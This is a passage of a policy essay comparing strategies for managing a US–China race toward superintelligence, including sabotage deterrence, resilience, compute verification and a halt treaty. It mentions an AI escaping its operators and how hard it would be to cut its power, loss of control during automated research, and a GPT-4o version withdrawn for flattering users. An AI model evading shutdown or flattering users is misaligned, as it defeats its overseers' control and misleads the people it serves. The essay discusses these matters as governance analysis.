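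Spreading the work across many ordinary sites would be quicker. Training one large model across several sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange so much data. Separate teams of AI researchers have less need to share a building, so automated research may be easier to disperse than training. An attacker would then have to find and disable most of the sites at about the same time.

An attempt to disable even one datacentre could fail. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how American authorities could cut the electricity to an AI that had escaped its operators. It finds that they could not do so quickly within the law and might struggle to locate the hardware. In two recent events, backup power kept datacentres running after they lost their connection to the grid. Foreign saboteurs would not worry about American law, but they would face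 the same practical difficulties. Milder attacks may therefore fail more often than MAIM assumes, leaving a state to choose between giving up and launching a much more violent attack.

Sabotage is also less effective if a model's owner has kept copies elsewhere, because destroying a datacentre would not then destroy the model. Researchers would also remember what they had learned. The project would lose time and computing power, but it could restart on other chips if the state had enough of them.

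A state that is behind can also copy its rival's models instead of attacking. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes Chinese developers doing this through unauthorised distillation. The defender of MAIM counts theft of a model as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between two states. Theft is less provocative than damaging a datacentre and may serve China better, if China has the chips to run what it steals. But theft addresses only the fear of dominance, and it makes loss of control more likely because it gives another state the means to begin a recursion.

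Some sabotage would work despite fortified buildings and backup copies. Delaney notes that if a state corrupted its rival's AI, or merely claimed to have done so, the rival might no longer trust the system with military tasks. That could prevent a decisive advantage without stopping the research. However, secretly tampering with a very capable AI is dangerous because it may also make the AI harder for its owner to control.

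### Whether threats can replace negotiation

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM can provide stability without long treaty negotiations, because states only have to recognise the situation they are in. They also argue that a state can use the threat of an attack to demand inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see, and it cannot see the rival's research until its threat has secured inspections. To avoid this problem, it would have to threaten something else that the rival values, which comes close to blackmail.

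In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that the minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties but that "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". They see deterrence as a way to reach an agreement, since states will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage could be one.

This answers part of the objection, because a state can make a first demand based on what its spies tell it, without full access. But it also implies that threats alone are not enough. Delaney likewise thinks that whether MAIM could last for years depends on verification, since a state that is unsure of its rival will be under pressure to break out first.

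Inspections would be especially hard to get this way because they can help an enemy attack, a problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Under MAIM, the enemy has announced that it may attack, and it could use an inspector's map of a country's datacentres as a list of targets. A government might accept this risk if it was confident that the other side would attack only after a clear violation. For that, the two sides would need to agree on what counts as a violation, and such an agreement would already do most of what a treaty does.

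In the ABM Treaty, the superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles, much as MAIM would discourage states from protecting their datacentres. But they negotiated that treaty, and neither gave up a large lead by signing it. The United States would give one up under MAIM, so it has more reason than China to refuse.

Staying vulnerable to sabotage also carries a risk that forgoing missile defence did not. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies, so that rivals can monitor and disrupt the companies' work without missiles. The same weaknesses could let criminals or terrorists steal a dangerous model, which Hendrycks and colleagues are equally determined to prevent. Companies would need security that stopped criminals but let in foreign intelligence services, which would be hard to achieve and would get harder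 as AI gave criminals the skills of a state.

Some treaty advocates would also use force. Abecassis recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky would have states agree on a limit first and use force to uphold it, while Hendrycks and colleagues would start with the threat and hope it leads to an agreement.

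Negotiating the agreement first makes the threat more credible, because both sides have accepted the limit and inspectors can report who broke it. Governments could make the threat sooner if they didn't wait for an agreement, but until they signed one, each would have to decide alone, using its own intelligence, whether to risk war over a rival's laboratory.

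## Resilience, reassurance and negotiated limits as alternatives

Instead of threatening sabotage, a state that fears a rival's bid for superintelligence could prepare to withstand whatever the rival does, make its own projects less tempting to attack, or negotiate limits that bind both sides. A government can start building resilience immediately and on its own, but resilience would not stop a rival from losing control of its AI. A negotiated halt might prevent that, but only if both governments wanted it and had worked out before a crisis how to verify it.

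### Three ways to avert an attack

In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller asks how a country building advanced AI can keep a frightened rival from attacking. He describes three approaches, which a government can combine.

| Approach | What the builder does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Intercepts attacks, hides or hardens sites, keeps spare capacity | It pays in advance, and the attacker can pick whatever it left exposed |
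| Threaten | Promises to retaliate | The rival may doubt the promise or expect to stay anonymous |
| Reassure | Shares technology, opens projects to view, leaves them vulnerable | The rival knows that the builder could change its mind |

Protection works better against missiles than against hackers. An attack that costs almost nothing may be worth trying even if it will probably fail.

To deter attacks on its AI projects, a state has to threaten more than equal damage, because a country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own projects to destroy the leader's. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen. A state can make its threats more believable by putting datacentres near civilians, which would make attacking the datacentres a more serious escalation. Supporters of MAIM recommend building them far from cities, which is better advice because building them near civilians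 adds credibility only by putting more people in danger.

Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. Nobody could bomb American datacentres anonymously, since American sensors would detect the attack and few countries could carry one out. But a state that corrupts a training run or bribes an engineer may expect to stay hidden, in which case the threat of punishment would do little to deter it. Mueller is somewhat reassured that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. Training runs also sometimes fail on their own, and a nervous government could blame a rival for an ordinary fault.

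These approaches can conflict. A country cannot fully protect its projects and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival, and technology shared as a goodwill gesture may make the rival better at attacking. Spare capacity and better ways to trace attacks threaten nobody, so they are sensible under almost any strategy. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. Trump exaggerated in this way when he claimed that "whoever wins AI wins".

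These measures address the fear of dominance, and the war that fear might cause, but not the danger that the builder will lose control. A well-defended project with poor safety practices could be more dangerous than an exposed one, because outsiders would have no way to stop it.

### Resilience in place of sabotage

Mazarr would build a whole strategy on these less provocative measures. In his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would gather as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for harm from AI. This preparation is the most important part and includes much stronger computer security, disaster recovery plans, and practice at running essential services when systems fail.

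Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither superpower could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM requires each side to remain able to disable the other's AI projects. He prefers AI projects that could survive an attack and a government that could still retaliate.

Mazarr's strategy depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps and at different times in different fields. No single advance would then let a country dominate the rest, and the main dangers would be a growing number of accidents and terrorist attacks. He accepts that one sharp threshold could change this. The doubling of progress that METR found at Anthropic fits his gradual path, but a tenfold speed-up might not. If a state saw its rival pulling ahead that fast, its incentive to break its promise would be strongest at the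 time when keeping it mattered most.

Mazarr does not rely heavily on good faith, since he thinks there is too little trust for promises to be enough. But two of his recommendations conflict. He wants the United States to know as much as possible about China's projects while hiding and dispersing its own. If China did the same, each government would know less about the other and have more reason to assume the worst.

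In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar approach that requires no promises from China. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. This strategy does not depend on a particular forecast, but it is easier to prepare for drone swarms and cyberattacks, which already exist, than for a weapon that nobody has invented.

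Both proposals mainly address dominance, though resilience would also reduce the damage from some catastrophes. RAND argues in another paper that the ability to recover from disruption caused by AI becomes more valuable as the risks grow, and could determine whether a nation survives. That is plausible for a botnet that shuts down banks and power stations, but not for a disaster that leaves nobody able to organise a recovery. Scher and colleagues also expect some new technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to favour the attacker so heavily that no affordable defence exists.

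### Paying to keep options open

In September 2026 RAND published "Freedom of Action", a strategy for a government that does not know which of these forecasts to believe. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises it in *Import AI 473* and takes its main lesson to be that the United States should spend money now so that it can still choose later. The money would go to AI safety, tools for monitoring AI at home and abroad, ways to verify possible agreements, and emergency plans.

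RAND compares seven strategies, from American dominance to a worldwide moratorium. The choice among them depends on five questions that nobody can yet answer.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous for its benefits? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist in a stable way? | Build it and use it | Restrain or suppress it |
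| Can states restrain AI by cooperating? | Negotiate limits | Only coercion could impose them |
| Can one state gain a decisive advantage? | Racing alone may make sense | No state can dictate terms |
| Can technology controls suppress a rival's programme? | A state could enforce limits by force | A rival can carry on regardless |

One of the seven, which RAND calls deterrence, differs from MAIM. The United States would halt its own most advanced development and then use every kind of national power to prevent foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary. The most pessimistic option is to build self-sufficient settlements where some people might survive.

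Freedom of Action covers both dominance and catastrophe, and it makes no firm assumption about whether China will act in good faith. Its best feature is early funding for verification technology, because negotiators cannot offer inspections that nobody knows how to carry out. But some options disappear while a government waits. A moratorium, for example, gets harder to enforce as models become able to do more of their developers' research. Preparing for one option can also undermine another, since a country that spends heavily on staying ahead will have trouble persuading China that it wants to develop superintelligence jointly. Clark thinks the United States is following the acceleration strategy, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

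### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps recommends speed for a different reason. In her chapter in the RAND collection, she concludes that a long approach to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Uncertainty makes the dilemma worse, because a state that cannot tell what its rival has or intends will assume the worst. Kreps points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the superpowers understood each other poorly.

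Kreps also hopes that AGI itself would reduce misunderstandings. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and rivals that ran similar simulations might expect similar consequences. She acknowledges that leaders could trust such forecasts too much, and that shared systems could spread the same mistake to everyone.

Kreps's proposal addresses the fear of dominance. It requires only enough published test results and information about computing power for governments to follow each other's progress, not full openness. That much is not available today, because companies keep their best models and much of the evidence about them private. Kreps admits that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that does not.

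Clear information can also make war more likely. A rival that is certain it will soon fall hopelessly behind has the motive for preventive war that Fearon and Powell describe. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it arrives in the next few years, the uncertain period will be short even if no one speeds up, and her point about openness will be more useful than her point about speed.

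Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem. He notes that outside testers sometimes used to have many months with a new model before its release, but by 2025 they usually had days or weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also wrote in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage accepts that tests are shorter partly because testing methods have improved, but flaws that companies could easily have found still reached the public. These were small harms from consumer products, so they are evidence of how companies respond to competition but not of how large a disaster would be.

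Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons on both sides react to each other too fast for people to intervene. Kreps's faster race would leave less time to prevent one. On balance, Brundage has the better case, because a government can reduce uncertainty by sharing information without speeding up.

### Common standards and ways to check them

Brundage wants the United States and China to agree on minimum standards, starting where both would benefit. Under these standards, people would keep oversight of AI, developers would protect the most capable models from theft, and widely available AI would not help anyone make weapons of mass destruction. The standard on theft contradicts the argument that companies should stay exposed to foreign spies. Brundage compares AI to nuclear command systems, which each country would generally prefer the other to keep secure.

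His plan mainly addresses catastrophe. Because he expects each side to suspect the other of cheating, the plan needs a way to check what computers are doing. A chip can carry out only so many operations each second. If inspectors know how many chips a country has and what most of them did, they can work out how much computing is unaccounted for, which is called "dark compute".

Inspectors could leave only a small share of a country's chips unaccounted for. In a country with a million H200 chips, about 75,000 could finish a frontier-scale training run of 10^26 operations in 40 days. Inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of the chips to rule out one such run in that time.

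Inspectors who counted operations still could not tell whether a known group of chips was being used to answer customers' questions or to run automated researchers. Brundage suggests special hardware that could confirm certain facts about a model without revealing the rest. Governments would punish violations in steps, beginning with cutting off the supply of chips or switching chips off remotely. They would use force only as a last resort, against a state that had broken an agreed rule. Brundage warns that verifying past arms agreements took years of research and negotiation, which is the main reason to doubt that such a system would be ready in time.

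### A cartel to mark military AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" that would make military systems easy to recognise without limiting AI itself. Members might require armies to use special chips, separate networks, hidden digital marks and systems that can explain their decisions. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same rules to buy its military AI.

There is a precedent for drawing such a line. In the early 1960s, long-range missiles and space-launch rockets looked much alike. By the 1970s, the superpowers kept missiles in hardened underground silos, while space agencies still launched liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground. Governments did this to protect the missiles and lift heavier satellites, but it also made the two easier to tell apart.

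Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join out of self-interest. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in lost sales. Armies are becoming large customers for AI, so they could use their contracts to give AI companies a similar incentive.

The cartel's members need not trust each other, but cheating must be unprofitable. Vaynman and Volpe specify that the cartel can work only if no member could gain a large or lasting advantage in secret, and if the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. These conditions exclude the case that makes superintelligence frightening, in which one country could gain such an advantage. The cartel could make ordinary military competition less suspicious, and so help a little with the problem of strategic dominance, but it would do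 nothing to prevent loss of control in a civilian laboratory.

### An agreement to halt

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is meant mainly to prevent catastrophe, but it would also stop the race for dominance for as long as everyone obeyed it. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council and bring in other countries with offers of security and access to AI, or with sanctions. The United States and China both have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

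The draft treaty assumes that each government will suspect the other of hiding a project. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use and informants, and inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. The treaty's numerical limits fit together fairly well. Running at 40% of its rated speed, a group of 16 top-end chips, the most allowed outside a monitored site, could pass the threshold for monitored training (10^22 operations) in under three weeks. It would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10^24.

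A larger hidden group of chips is the greater worry. In the example of a country with a million chips, 750 could reach 10^24 FLOP in 40 days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the total. A cheat could break a stricter cap with fewer hidden chips, but the resulting model would also be weaker, at least until someone found better algorithms.

The draft restricts research because more efficient algorithms would weaken its limit on training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, while a newer estimate by Ho and colleagues puts the factor at six. At the faster rate, a training run at the 10^24 limit would, after about two and a half years, match one 100 times larger today. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that medium-sized training runs used only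 approved methods. This is more feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but monitoring scientists could easily become oppressive.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it after researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years and countries have set up a jointly monitored project.

They admit there is no political will for such a treaty today and propose starting with smaller steps. The treaty is meant to take effect before any AI can automate AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI already does 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, so a treaty signed in 2027 might need much more intrusive controls than the draft contains. Existing chips would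 also survive, so a country that withdrew could restart quickly.

In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries deliberately leave their computing power vulnerable to destruction by one another. This arrangement combines a negotiated limit with something close to MAIM. Publishing research would expose a secret breakthrough more reliably than interviewing scientists, but it would also give every advance to countries outside the deal, so the delay would depend mostly on controlling chips.

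Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's writers, says in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through the rival plans in as much depth. The criticism is fair because writing out a plan month by month can reveal contradictions, but it does not make the plan more likely to happen. The timetable is already doubtful, since the same group now expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, two years before its imagined deal.

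### Three months' warning

Suppose American intelligence reports that a Chinese laboratory will begin fully automated research within three months. The report might be wrong. If a rival is about to start in one three-month period out of ten, and the agencies raise the alarm in 80% of those periods and 20% of the others, then only 31% of alarms are correct. The figures are invented, but any warning of a rare event has this problem.

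Waiting for proof also risks letting China gain ground. If American research continued at its old pace while Chinese research ran at twice that pace for three months, the United States would lose three months of relative progress. If Chinese research ran at ten times that pace, the United States would lose 27 months.

| Proposal | What the US government could do in three months | What it would still lack |
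|---|---|---|
| Protection | Copy models to other sites, repair software, guard key staff | Buried datacentres |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Promise not to attack, watch the project, strengthen essential services | A way to make the project safer |
| AGI Rideout | Prepare its existing defences | Defences against new weapons |
| Freedom of Action | Use whatever plans it has already paid for | Any option it neglected |
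| Faster, open race | Publish its own progress and ask China to do the same | Proof that China's figures are complete |
| Common standards | Ask that people approve each new generation of AI | Tested means of verification |
| AI cartel | Very little, since the research is civilian | Rules for civilian laboratories |
| Halt agreement | Propose that both countries freeze large training runs | Inspectors and reliable records of chips |

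The resilience measures are the safest immediate response, because they would be worth having even if the warning were false. They would not make the Chinese laboratory less likely to lose control. To reduce that risk, the American government would need China to stop or accept supervision, and a promise not to attack gives China no reason to do either. MAIM would give China a reason by threatening sabotage, but with a 31% chance that the warning was correct, the United States would probably be risking a war over a false alarm.

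A temporary freeze on both sides seems the most sensible offer. The two governments could use their new channel for AI incidents to ask about the project, and exchange visits to a few of their largest datacentres while they talked. Such visits could miss a hidden site, and a freeze on training would not stop existing models from doing research. The freeze would at least give both sides more time and burden them equally. If the halt treaty were already in force, inspectors could check the report against their own records, and other countries would have agreed in advance how to respond.

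Beijing is more likely than Washington to receive the warning, because American companies are ahead. A Chinese leader who read Anthropic's warning to investors about dramatic acceleration would face the same choices and might ask the United States for the freeze. The American government would then have to stop its own companies while they were winning, which Trump has shown no sign of wanting to do.
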